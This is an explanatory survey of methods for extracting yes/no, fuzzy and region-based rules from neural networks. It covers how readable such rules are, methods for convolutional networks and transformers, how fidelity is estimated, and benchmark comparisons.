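Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, compared two descriptions of small neural networks with six inputs, a decision tree and a list of weights that the reader multiplies by the inputs and adds up. Comparing that sum with a threshold amounts to a single oblique rule, so the study also tested yes/no conditions against an oblique one.

In 27,600 trials, 340 participants predicted a network's answer or changed one input to reverse it. They were given the tree, the weights or both. The weights helped most with wine quality, where the inputs have a roughly linear effect, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effect isn't linear. People were significantly less accurate when they applied the tree from memory than when they could see it, but there was no significant drop for the weights. With either description, they were worse at reversing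 an answer than at predicting one.

Two studies suggest that people's preferences about explanations are separate from how explanations affect their decisions. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people compared short and long explanations of a meeting schedule and preferred the shorter ones, especially when the difference in length was larger. But in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), rule-based explanations did not significantly change how often people agreed with a system's prediction or how confident they were in their own decisions.

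### Long lists and M-of-N counts

*Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* (Duch, Setiono and Żurada, 2004) describes ordinary yes/no rules as the simplest and most comprehensible way to express knowledge. A reader can check the conditions one at a time and stop at the first one that fails.

An M-of-N rule takes more work to read. For "at least 5 of these 10", the reader must check at least five conditions, and possibly all ten, while keeping count. The reader also has a harder time seeing what would change the answer. If exactly five conditions hold, losing any one of them makes the rule false, but if seven hold, losing one makes no difference. Duch and colleagues add that the region where such a rule is true can have a complex shape, even though its borders are parallel to the axes.

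### When fuzzy words mean something

"Temperature is high" sounds clear, but its meaning depends on the membership function behind "high". Designers who want readable fuzzy rules usually put these constraints on the terms for each input:

- There are only a few terms. Many designers stop at about seven, following the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate of how many items people can hold in mind.
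- Each term fully applies (to degree 1) to at least one possible value.
- Each term has a single peak or plateau, so "medium" can't apply at 2 and 8 but not at 5.
- Neighbouring terms overlap only partly, so that people can tell them apart.
- Every possible value belongs to at least one term to a reasonable degree, such as 0.5.
- A word has the same membership function in every rule.

The triangles for "low", "medium" and "high" with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1 meet all six. Terms extracted from a trained network often fail at least one. A radial basis function network gives every hidden unit its own version of each word. REX's Iris rules include two terms for petal length whose peaks nearly coincide. In the interactive-or version of the example unit, neither condition ever fully applies.

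### The dispute over exact fuzzy rules

The case for the interactive-or rules of Benítez, Castro and Requena is that there are few of them and that their conditions are worded like "x₁ is more than about 0.5". Critics object to the operator that joins the conditions. Duch and colleagues leave out fuzzy rules with more sophisticated versions of "and" because they are hard to grasp intuitively. They don't list the interactive-or among these operators, but their objection applies to it at least as strongly, since it is neither "and" nor "or".

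If the first condition holds to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.2, the interactive-or gives 0.69. If the second holds only to degree 0.05, the result falls to 0.32. A reader can't tell from either condition alone whether the result will be above 0.5.

A single rule is easier to follow if we treat the degrees as odds. A degree of 0.9 is 9 to 1 and a degree of 0.2 is 1 to 4, so multiplying them gives 9 to 4, or a degree of 0.69. The conditions are then evidence for and against, much like the weights that Rawshan and colleagues' participants used successfully. But those participants had one set of six weights, whereas a network usually gives several rules, and the reader must combine their results. The critics therefore seem right about whole networks, although the operator is easier to understand than it looks.

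### Looking at a polytope

Oblique conditions also combine inputs that people normally keep apart, such as 0.4 times a patient's age plus 0.02 times their blood pressure. Duch and colleagues compare this to "mixing apples with oranges" and consider polyhedral shapes built from several such conditions incomprehensible. An older study by Hayete and Bienkowska, cited by Lage and colleagues, found a preference for tree tests that use one input at a time. Rawshan and colleagues' wine results show that people can still do well with a single weighted sum when a display helps them. A region of a ReLU network is much harder to read because every hidden unit contributes an inequality. With 50 hidden units and ten inputs, one region can have up to 500 coefficients, although some of the inequalities may be redundant.

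To understand a polytope, people therefore need a simpler view of it. Take the region where x₁ + x₂ + x₃ > 2, with all three inputs between 0 and 1. This is one corner of a cube, and there are three common ways to show it:

- A projection onto x₁ and x₂ shows all the pairs for which some value of x₃ gives "yes". Here these are the pairs with x₁ + x₂ > 1.
- A slice fixes x₃. At x₃ = 0.5, the answer is "yes" when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and at x₃ = 0 it is never "yes".
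- A bounding box gives the range of each input. All three ranges run from 0 to 1, so the box is the whole cube, which has six times the volume of the region.

The projection shows where "yes" is possible, but not where it is certain. The slice is exact for only one value of x₃. With ten inputs, a slice fixes eight of them. Trying three values for each gives 6,561 slices for one pair of inputs, and there are 45 pairs. Melnik and Pollack's projections and cuts were useful mainly for answering specific questions, such as whether a region had dents or branches.

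### How the rules combine

A rule's meaning depends on what happens when other rules apply to the same input. Suppose a bank uses three rules:

1. if income is above £40,000, then approve
2. if debts are above £10,000, then refuse
3. if the applicant has missed a payment, then refuse

An applicant with an income of £50,000, debts of £12,000 and a missed payment meets all three conditions. If the bank uses the first matching rule, it approves the loan. If each rule counts as one vote, the bank refuses by two to one. If the first rule has a weight of 3 and the others 1, the bank approves by three to two. Duch and colleagues also mention using the rule with the fewest false positives, or checking which class is most common among the training examples in the overlap.

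In an ordered list, the first matching rule decides, so each rule applies only if none of the rules above it match. The second rule therefore means "if income is at most £40,000 and debts are above £10,000, then refuse". The hundredth rule has 99 such extra conditions, none of them written next to it. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and others found that people described a model's decision boundaries faster and more accurately from unordered rule sets than from ordered lists.

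A default class can make a rule set just as hard to read. Mereani and Howe's exact rules treat a script as malicious by default, so to confirm that a script is malicious, a reader has to check that none of the 2,560 rules for harmless scripts applies.

Fuzzy rules usually apply together, each to some degree. Suppose two rules for "yes" hold to degrees 0.4 and 0.35, and one rule for "no" holds to degree 0.5. If we use only the strongest rule, the answer is "no". If we add up the degrees for each class, the answer is "yes", with 60% of the total. When the consequents are numbers, the output may not match any single rule, as with the fan controller's speed.

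Decision trees avoid the problem because each input reaches only one leaf. Boxes proved by validity interval analysis can overlap, but two boxes with different answers can't overlap, since the network gives only one answer for each input. A reader can therefore rely on one proved rule without checking the others.

### Inputs without names

Rules about individual pixels are equally hard to read in yes/no, fuzzy or oblique form. A reader learns equally little about why a network recognised a cat from "pixel 412 is above 0.6", "pixel 412 is bright" or "0.3 times pixel 412 minus 0.1 times pixel 413 is above 0.2".

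In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by adding conditions on small squares of the image. A separate network estimates how likely each square is to belong to each class. In one rule for the handwritten digit 0, three squares must look like parts of a 0 and one pixel must be dark. The rule covers 3,362 training images. Readers can see its squares marked on the picture.

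The conditions are harder to interpret for colour photographs. One rule for trucks depends partly on how much a square looks like a frog, which Boutay and colleagues attribute to its colours. The separate network that classifies the squares is also unexplained, so a reader can't tell why a square looks like part of a frog. That network classifies only 51% of the digit squares and 33% of the photo squares correctly.

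The rules are short, with three to four conditions on average, but there are 1,825 of them for the digits and 22,233 for the photographs. A digit also triggers about 14 rules that give the same answer as the network, so no single rule is the explanation.

Other methods use named concepts such as "wheel" or "grass", but people can handle only a limited number of these too. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, who recommend at most 32 concepts per explanation. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and people were most accurate with no more than 8.

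## Which networks can each method handle?

Methods that use only a network's outputs can describe almost any classifier, but methods that use its weights usually work with just one type of activation function and may also restrict the network's depth, inputs or training.

The table lists these requirements for the main propositional, fuzzy and region-based methods, in that order. Two of the methods are recent. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (Bologna, Boutay and colleagues, 2025) presents FidexGlo, which extracts yes/no rules from several kinds of classifier. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that extracts oblique rules from networks with an unusual activation function. A "special network" is one that must be built or trained with extraction in mind.

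| Method | Activation function | Depth | Inputs | Special network? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | any | any | any | no | class |
| Truth tables | any | any | a few yes/no inputs | no | class |
| Subset search | outputs near 0 or 1 | usually one hidden layer | yes/no | no | class |
| Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N | sigmoid, outputs near 0 or 1 | set by the specialists' rules | yes/no | yes | class |
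| DeepRED, ECLAIRE | any | any | any | no | class |
| FidexGlo | staircase in the first layer, then any | any | any | yes | class |
| REX | any | any | numbers | no | class |
| RBF equivalence | Gaussian | one hidden layer | numbers | no | number |
| Interactive-or rules | sigmoid | one hidden layer, more in the 2002 version | numbers | no | number |
| REFuNN | units that fire above a certain sum | one hidden layer | degrees of fuzzy terms | yes | class |
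| Łukasiewicz networks | sum cut off at 0 and 1 | any | numbers from 0 to 1 | yes | either |
| Validity interval analysis | any that always rises | any | any | no | class |
| DIBA | threshold | any | a few numbers | no | class |
| EC-DT | ReLU | any | numbers | no | either |
| Bern2Edge | Bernstein polynomial | any | numbers | yes | class |

Methods that match a network exactly tend to have the strictest requirements, because each relies on an algebraic property of a particular activation function. A Gaussian unit splits into one curve per input, a sigmoid turns a sum into an interactive-or, and a ReLU consists of straight pieces. Many transformers use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, and EC-DT can't divide these networks into linear pieces because GELU is curved. DeepRED and ECLAIRE don't have this problem, because they only record each unit's output as a number, but their rules only approximate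 the network.

The truth table is the only method here that accepts any kind of network and guarantees a complete match, but it works only with a small number of yes/no inputs.

The last column depends on whether a method rewrites the network's formula or learns rules from its outputs. A rewritten formula can produce a number, such as a house price. Most other methods need classes, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that continuous outputs typically have to be divided into ranges first. The rules then can't distinguish two prices in the same range.

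### What the 2023 review found

The December 2023 review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues covers 89 papers on feedforward networks and leaves out fuzzy rules. It traces the field's rise, decline and recent revival since 1988. Most of the methods it covers suit shallow networks with at most three hidden layers.

The review's tables have 82 entries covering 81 distinct methods. In 24 entries, the method uses only the network's outputs. In 29, it reads the internals of a trained network, and in the other 29, it requires changes such as pruning or special training. The last figure is probably too low. For example, the review lists DIMLP, the type of network behind FidexGlo, as needing no changes, although its first layer must have a special form.

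For deep networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues recommend methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs. They base this on four properties that Thrun considered desirable: no restrictions on architecture, no restrictions on training, correct rules, and compact but expressive rules. These methods work with any architecture and training procedure, but, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues acknowledge in their review, they don't guarantee correct rules because they only approximate the network. Bologna and colleagues are more pessimistic and cite a 2019 study to argue that simple decision trees generally give poor fidelity and accuracy on deep networks.

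### Do fuzzy rules need a special network?

In *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, Holeňa (2005) claimed that every existing method for extracting fuzzy rules relied on a specialised network. The structure of such a network mirrors the rules. In his example, each hidden unit represents one fuzzy condition, and the output is the degree to which a combination of these conditions holds. A network trained for ordinary prediction is unlikely to have this structure.

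The claim fits REFuNN and fuzzy ARTMAP, but it was already wrong in 2005. Benítez, Castro and Requena had shown in 1997 that ordinary sigmoid networks are equivalent to fuzzy rules. Holeňa might have objected that these rules join their conditions with the interactive-or, which isn't the "and" of any standard fuzzy logic. That objection doesn't apply to REX, published in 2003, which computes "and" as the smallest of the conditions' truth degrees, as standard Gödel logic does. REX also needs only the network's outputs.

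Holeňa described a method that extracts fuzzy rules from ordinary networks by replacing their activation functions with piecewise linear ones and then building a formula in a version of Łukasiewicz logic. Some of the steps take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) rises from 16 at n = 2 to more than four billion at n = 5. Holeňa concluded that the algorithm wasn't practical without simplifications.

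### Portable methods and purpose-built networks

A portable method can describe a model that we can only query, such as one a company offers over the internet. It also describes the model that people actually use rather than a replacement. But because it relies only on the answers to its queries, it can miss a pattern like the ten-input XOR or a stray region far from the data.

Region-based methods can be portable too. Melnik's *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis* (2002) presents a method that works on any classifier with decision regions, and the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of inputs. It avoids DIBA's exponential growth by not listing every region. Instead, it gives qualitative information about how a model separates its classes, which researchers can also use to compare different types of model.

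Rules can be much easier to obtain from a purpose-built network. Leandro argues that extraction after training, as in Towell and Shavlik's method, leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap", while a Łukasiewicz network with suitable weights is itself the formula. This criticism is fair for the methods he discusses, but it doesn't apply to all extraction after training, since EC-DT and the interactive-or rules match trained networks exactly.

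The main drawback, as with Łukasiewicz networks, is that rules from a purpose-built network explain an existing one only if the two behave alike.

### Fidex for ensembles and support vector machines

FidexGlo needs only one change to a neural network, a special first layer. Each input passes through its own unit, whose activation function is a staircase approximation of a sigmoid. Suppose the input is age, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the staircase has 50 steps between −5 and 5 standard deviations. The unit's output then changes only at ages 0, 2, 4, ..., 100. Ages 62.5 and 63.5 produce the same output, so every boundary that involves age must lie at one of these 51 values.

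Fidex explains a single case. It starts with an empty rule, which covers every training example, and repeatedly adds the threshold condition that raises the rule's fidelity most. It stops when the model gives the same class to every training example the rule covers, or when the rule reaches a set number of conditions. FidexGlo runs Fidex on every training example, then selects rules, widest coverage first, until they cover the whole training set. FidexGlo's running time grows with the square of the number of examples.

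The same procedure works for an ensemble, a group of models that combine their answers. Averaging the outputs of several networks produces one larger network, whose possible thresholds are those of all its members. The trees in a random forest already contain thresholds, but a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a subset of the training examples, needs the staircase layer in front of it.

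On a radar data set with 34 inputs, Bologna and colleagues used about 21 rules to describe an ensemble of 25 neural networks, with 97.8% fidelity. A support vector machine with a curved boundary needed about 25 rules (97.3% fidelity), and a random forest of 100 trees needed about 29 (98.5%). These rules are short and fairly faithful, but Fidex checks them only on training examples. A new input may match no rule, in which case Fidex can generate one.

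### Bern2Edge

Gamal El-Din and colleagues developed Bern2Edge mainly to run networks on small, low-power chips. Their method extracts rules from a new network, the student, after training it to imitate the existing one, the teacher. This training is called distillation. Each of the student's units has its own adjustable activation curve, a Bernstein polynomial, which can rise and fall several times.

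The shape of these curves determines the possible conditions. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes the sum 2x₁ − x₂, and its curve rises up to 0.3, falls until 0.8, and then rises again. Bern2Edge cuts the curve at these turning points and at some other points. One of the resulting conditions is

0.3 ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8,

which describes a slanted band in the input space. Bern2Edge combines bands from different units into polytopes, gives each the class that is most common among the training examples inside it, and selects a small set. A shallow decision tree handles inputs that match no rule. Bern2Edge doesn't prove that the student gives the same answer throughout a polytope.

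On the MAGIC particle-physics data, Bern2Edge produced 44 rules on average and ECLAIRE produced 396, at almost the same accuracy (84.4% and 84.6%). Bern2Edge's rules are also shorter in total, but this difference is smaller than the difference in rule counts because each band in a Bern2Edge rule can involve three inputs. The 44 rules contain up to about 245 weights, plus two limits for each band, while ECLAIRE's rules contain about 1,500 conditions, each on a single input.

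The fidelity figures are harder to compare. Gamal El-Din and colleagues report 91.8% for Bern2Edge and 89.4% for ECLAIRE, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues themselves reported 87.4% for ECLAIRE on this task. More importantly, Bern2Edge's figure seems to measure agreement with the student network, whereas ECLAIRE's rules describe the original network. So the comparison doesn't show how well Bern2Edge's rules match the original network, which is what someone with an existing network would want to know.

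### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image to detect patterns, and later layers combine those patterns. Rule extraction methods for these networks differ mainly in what their rules test. FidexGlo's rules test the brightness of single pixels.

Bologna and colleagues put the staircase layer in front of the sixteen-layer VGG network and trained it further on three tasks. The table shows the averages over ten trials.

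| Task | Network accuracy | Rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 6,064 | 5.6 | 96.4% |
| Happy faces against all others | 90.8% | 6,765 | 4.4 | 93.1% |
| Cracks in buildings | 99.9% | 1,104 | 14.2 | 99.3% |

The extracted rules have high fidelity, but there are many of them. For faces, there is about one rule for every four training images, so the rules are closer to a list of examples than to a summary. The fidelity for faces is also less impressive than it looks, because about 75% of the test images belong to the "not happy" class. One extraction took about thirteen hours on 128 processors.

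Some rules do show what the network responds to. Many of the crack rules require a dark pixel near the centre of the image and a bright one elsewhere. Some of the rules for happy faces test pixels at the teeth or the corners of the mouth. But a condition on a fixed pixel tests something else if the face moves. In one published example, the condition meant for the teeth falls on the lower lip.

Rules whose conditions test learned features avoid this problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes NeSyFOLD, which uses a convolutional network's filters as the concepts in its rules. This works best when each filter detects one recognisable thing. The rules explain how the concepts lead to a class, but not how the network detects them.

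### Transformers

Transformers are the networks behind current large language models. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use attention to pass information between them. Vision transformers do the same with pieces of an image.

According to the same review, NeSyFOLD's approach doesn't carry over easily to vision transformers, because they spread information across the network instead of giving each filter its own concept. NeSyViT therefore replaces the final classification layer with one whose units are trained to be either on or off, with only a few on for any image. The rules use these units as conditions, so they describe a modified network, as Bern2Edge's rules do.

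For language models, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Their rules describe attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal numbers down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The rules predict when a feature in a head's output becomes active, and they come in three forms:

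- A skip-gram rule promotes an output when two things appear in order. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule suppresses an output. If the city is Montreal, "speaks" no longer promotes "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears. One feature, for example, tends to respond more strongly when "games" occurs several times.

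Friedman and colleagues found skip-gram rules by using the weights to calculate two scores for each pair of input features. One score measures how strongly the later feature attends to the earlier one, and the other measures how strongly the earlier feature promotes the output feature. They ranked up to 10,000 pairs and kept the best. The rules predict that the output feature is active if the text contains any of these pairs.

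About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, although the match was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy, because it compared the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly with 100 that didn't activate it at all. It left out texts with weak activation, which are probably the hardest to predict. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. At 100 rules per feature, this sample alone would need 1.44 million rules.

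Absence rules show why it isn't enough to look at examples that activate a feature. One feature responds to "://" followed by "com", which suggests that it detects web addresses. But the word "twitter" draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss this exception. Such exceptions seem to be common, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of features with a possible absence rule: over a quarter, over a third, and a majority.

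The conditions in the first layer refer to tokens, so a person can read them directly, but those in later layers refer to features that also need to be explained. The outputs are also internal features, not the words that GPT-2 produces.

*Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) instead uses conditions on the prompt and the answer. A language model compares successful and failed attempts at a task and proposes yes/no properties that might separate them. A rule-learning program then combines these properties into rules that predict success, and later into rules for single neurons. The conditions are readable, but rules that predict whether a model will succeed don't describe what it will answer.

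Bern2Edge modifies a transformer but does not extract rules from it. Gamal El-Din and colleagues replaced the feedforward layers of TinyBERT4, a small four-layer language model, with Bernstein versions half as wide. The new model was as accurate as the original at judging whether film reviews were positive (90.5% against 90.4%). But the inputs to these layers are internal numbers without clear meanings, so the researchers expected rules about them to be hard to interpret.

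Nobody appears to have extracted propositional, fuzzy or region-based rules that describe a whole large language model. Even for GPT-2 small, the extracted rules describe only individual features in individual attention heads. Friedman and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the heads, include the feedforward layers and connect the rules across layers.

In principle, a complete set of rules exists for a language model, as for any network with discrete inputs and outputs. But GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10³⁰¹ texts of 64 tokens, so no program could list them all. The exact region methods for ReLU networks don't help, because attention multiplies quantities that each depend on the input, so the network is not piecewise linear.

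## How is a description tested against the network and against data?

Researchers usually test a description by running the rules and the network on the same inputs and counting how often they agree. This estimates the rules' fidelity to the network, but the estimate depends heavily on the choice of inputs. Researchers can instead prove that a rule holds for every input it covers, though this can take far more computation.

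### Estimating fidelity from a sample

Suppose we run a set of rules and a network on 400 new inputs and they give the same answer for 380. The estimated fidelity is 95%, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points (at 95% confidence). Even if the two agreed on all 400 inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.75%.

These margins apply only to inputs from the same source as the sample. The example unit outputs "yes" when x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example. The rule "if x₁ > 0.5, then yes, otherwise no" matches the unit on every example, but on only 75% of the whole square. More data of the same kind would never reveal the difference, just as it would be unlikely to reveal the stray regions that DIBA found far from the data.

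Testing a finite sample of inputs cannot, in general, show that the rules match the network on every input. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, points out that for any finite list of inputs and outputs, some ReLU network produces exactly those outputs. So for any set of test inputs, some networks match the rules on all of them and differ elsewhere.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) tested fidelity outside the training range by training a network on the middle 80% of incomes in the California Housing data and approximating the network with a linear formula. The formula's fidelity score was about 0.65 for incomes within and above the training range, but only 0.289 for incomes below it. Extracted rules, like this linear formula, can lose fidelity outside the training range.

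The test inputs should also be new to the extraction method. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, trained networks on 70% of each data set, then fitted rules to the networks' answers on the other 30%. They appear to have measured fidelity on those same inputs. An ordinary decision tree, one of their six methods, had an average fidelity of 100% on all eight data sets. A tree can achieve this by splitting until every leaf contains only one class, so the result is weak evidence of fidelity on new inputs. When Kopanja and colleagues added random noise to the inputs of the yeast data set, the tree scored only 0.126 for robustness, where 1 means that no answers changed. This suggests the tree had fitted individual inputs very closely, although the network's own answers may have changed too.

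### How fidelity limits accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy are linked through the network's own accuracy. Suppose a two-class network is right on 900 of 1,000 test inputs, and the rules agree with it on 950. In each of the 50 disagreements, either the network or the rules must be right. The accuracy of the rules depends on how these 50 cases divide:

| Network wrong, rules right | Network right, rules wrong | Accuracy of the rules |
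|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 95% |
| 25 | 25 | 90% |
| 0 | 50 | 85% |

The rules' accuracy therefore lies between 85% and 95%. The same limits apply with more than two classes, but then the rules' answer can differ from a wrong answer from the network and still be wrong.

At full fidelity, the rules' predictions always match the network's, so both are 90% accurate. For example, Kopanja and colleagues' decision trees matched the networks' accuracy on every data set, including wine, where both were right only 48.6% of the time.

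*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) aims for rules that match the network on every possible input. The method works on categorical inputs, such as colour or size, so numerical inputs must first be divided into ranges. For each unit, it lists conditions on the inputs and the linear formula the unit computes under each. It then combines these lists layer by layer. In one example, a small ReLU network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The extracted rules give "ripe" for red tomatoes that are medium or big, and "not ripe" otherwise. There are only six combinations of colour and size, so a reader can check each one against the network by hand. The guarantee is weaker for sigmoid hidden units, because the method treats them as either on or off.

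Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma arises on inputs that the network gets wrong. On such an input, the rules can copy the network's answer, which raises fidelity, or give the correct answer, which raises accuracy, but they can't do both. If a network is 90% accurate, for example, rules that are 95% accurate can match it on at most 95% of inputs. Zhou notes that many researchers had extracted rules more accurate than their networks. Pushing fidelity to 100% would have removed this advantage.

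Agreeing with the network improves both measures when the network is right, so with a network that is 90% accurate, the dilemma doesn't arise for nine inputs out of ten.

Fidelity also doesn't measure how accurate the network itself is. In *Faithful to What?*, the formula's fidelity was nearly the same for high incomes as for incomes in the training range, but the network's own predictions fitted the high-income data less well. The formula's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the training range and 0.086 smaller for high incomes.

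### Explaining a network or replacing it

Zhou proposes separating two goals that researchers had confused. In rule extraction *using* neural networks, the goal is an accurate and readable classifier, and the network is only a tool for getting one. Zhou would judge such rules by accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, and ignore fidelity. In rule extraction *for* neural networks, the goal is to understand the network. Zhou would then judge the rules by fidelity instead of accuracy, and considers it undesirable for them to be more accurate than the network, because they then don't show how it works.

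The rules in the first row of the table above disagree with the network only when it is wrong, so they are 95% accurate. A hospital that wants a readable diagnostic tool should use these rules instead of the network. But they would mislead a hospital that already uses the network and wants to find its faults, because they reproduce only 50 of its 100 mistakes. Their fidelity on those inputs is therefore 50%, compared with 95% overall. An audit should report fidelity on the network's mistakes separately.

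In 2004, Zhou regarded a good classifier as the main goal and understanding the network as secondary. Fidelity is the more important measure for anyone who has to explain a network already in use.

Researchers still don't always choose measures that fit their goal. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) observes that work on extracting rules from groups of decision trees compares methods by how well they predict and ignores fidelity. Trieu and Son measure fidelity only by comparing accuracies. They also took the fact that their method was more accurate than the other extraction methods they tested as a sign of high fidelity.

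### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations made after training must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model and make the original unnecessary. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) quote and reply to this argument in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*.

Imperfect rules can mislead people wherever they disagree with the network. Suppose a bank's network decides 10,000 loan applications and the rules agree with it on 95% of them, a fidelity of 95%. If the bank uses the rules to explain its decisions, 500 applicants receive reasons for the opposite decision. These applicants may also be concentrated in one group. Fidelity is still 95% if the rules match the network perfectly for 90% of applicants and only half the time for the remaining 10%.

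Rudin's claim that an explanation of a network must be wrong doesn't apply to exact methods such as EC-DT, whose rules are equivalent to the network. For such cases, she concludes that people should use the rules and discard the network. This makes sense if the rules are short, but an exact description may contain thousands of oblique rules, and people may still want a shorter, approximate one. Łukasiewicz networks can also be described exactly when every unit has an exact formula. When a unit doesn't have one, Leandro measures how closely the substitute formula matches the unit.

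The bank can partly solve its problem by running both the rules and the network on every application and withholding the explanation whenever they disagree. But the two can agree on a decision for different reasons. In the data where x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the rule "if x₁ > 0.5, then yes" gives the unit's answer every time, yet it wrongly implies that x₂ doesn't matter. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* uses the term "internal fidelity" for a match in the reasons as well, and calls it notably hard to assess. One way to estimate it is to check whether the same inputs most influence the model and its substitute.

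Hatherley and colleagues accept that such explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Scientists learn from simplified models they know to be false, and doctors rely on colleagues whose explanations don't describe exactly how they reached a judgement. In one experiment they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they saw maps of the image areas that had influenced the system. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed.

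Other experiments in their review support the critics. Some explanation methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In another study, explanations sometimes made people more likely to accept an automated answer without checking it.

Most of this evidence concerns explanations of single decisions, often in the form of highlighted images, so it doesn't transfer directly to rules for a whole network. The usefulness of approximate rules is easier to judge, because someone who applies them without mistakes will predict the network's answer correctly at a rate equal to the rules' fidelity. Rules with 95% fidelity are useful for understanding the network's general behaviour, but they aren't enough to justify an individual decision unless someone also checks that they agree with the network on that case.

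### What benchmark comparisons found

In *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, Vilone and Longo (2021) compared five extraction methods on 15 data sets. They used a network with two hidden layers for each data set and scored the rules on eight measures, including fidelity, accuracy and size.

TREPAN was one of the five methods. C4.5Rule-PANE generates extra inputs at random, has the network label them, and fits rules with a version of C4.5. REFNE also generates inputs, but searches for combinations of at most three conditions that lead to a single class. RxREN removes one input feature at a time and uses the resulting mistakes to find the range of values that matters for each class. The fifth method, RxNCM, is a variant of RxREN. The table gives the number of rules and the fidelity for seven of the data sets.

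| Data set | C4.5Rule-PANE | REFNE | RxREN | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1,152 rules, 97.9% | 822 rules, 47.7% | 4 rules, 69.7% | 9 rules, 90.0% |
| Bank marketing | 1,079 rules, 98.5% | 9 rules, 1.0% | 2 rules, 7.0% | 2 rules, 97.0% |
| Credit card default | 2,885 rules, 94.2% | 8,467 rules, 81.9% | 1 rule, 92.5% | 3 rules, 92.5% |
| Room occupancy | 397 rules, 99.4% | 326 rules, 69.6% | 1 rule, 71.4% | 2 rules, 95.9% |
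| Chess endgames | 24,769 rules, 32.9% | no rules | 1 rule, 22.0% | 9 rules, 23.1% |
| Letter recognition | 13,826 rules, 79.8% | 538 rules, 0.1% | 1 rule, 4.3% | 4 rules, 14.8% |
| Forest cover type | 150,534 rules, 77.0% | 103,187 rules, 46.0% | 18 rules, 5.2% | 9 rules, 44.8% |

C4.5Rule-PANE had the highest fidelity on all 15 data sets, but its rule sets were far too long to read. On the chess data, it produced almost as many rules as there are positions (28,056), yet agreed with the network on only a third of the positions. With at most nine rules, TREPAN did well on several two-class tasks but badly on tasks with many classes, such as recognising 26 letters.

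High fidelity can also mean very little when the network gives most inputs the same answer. On the credit card data, RxREN's single rule gives every customer the same answer and has 92.5% fidelity, because the network gives that answer to 92.5% of customers. TREPAN's three rules have no higher fidelity, and C4.5Rule-PANE's 2,885 rules exceed 92.5% by less than 2 percentage points.

RxREN had the opposite problem on the bank data. Its rules cover every customer but predict only one class, and they agree with the network 7% of the time. Always predicting the other class would have agreed 93% of the time, so TREPAN's 97% is only 4 points better than the best constant prediction. Reports of fidelity would be easier to interpret if they always included this baseline.

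Vilone and Longo used a statistical test to see whether any method ranked consistently higher than the others across the eight measures, and found that none did. But the test gives every measure the same weight, so a method with the best fidelity and the longest rules ends up in the middle. One method may still suit a particular purpose better than another. Someone who wanted a close match to the network would choose C4.5Rule-PANE, and someone who wanted a few readable rules would probably choose TREPAN.

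Fidelity and accuracy were strongly correlated in these tests, which may seem to contradict Zhou. Vilone and Longo explain that 12 of the 15 networks were right more than 70% of the time, so rules that copied them were usually right too.

Kopanja and colleagues repeated much of this comparison and added their own method, CORTEX, which grows a decision tree that penalizes mistakes on rare classes more heavily. CORTEX produced 10 to 53 rules on average, depending on the data set, while C4.5Rule-PANE produced 205 to 1,618. Fidelity was 84–100% for CORTEX and 79–100% for C4.5Rule-PANE, but these figures seem to come from the inputs used to fit the rules.

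Kopanja and colleagues' rule counts for TREPAN also look wrong. The averages on all eight data sets are between 1,505 and 1,530, and they rise by two to six rules from each data set to the next in the table's order. The standard deviation is always about 885. A program that never reset its rule counter would produce this pattern, since a total that climbs steadily from zero to about 3,060 over 100 runs has a mean of 1,530 and a standard deviation of about 883. If so, TREPAN produced only about two to six rules per data set, which would fit Vilone and Longo's results, and Kopanja and colleagues' conclusion that TREPAN produces the most rules would be false.

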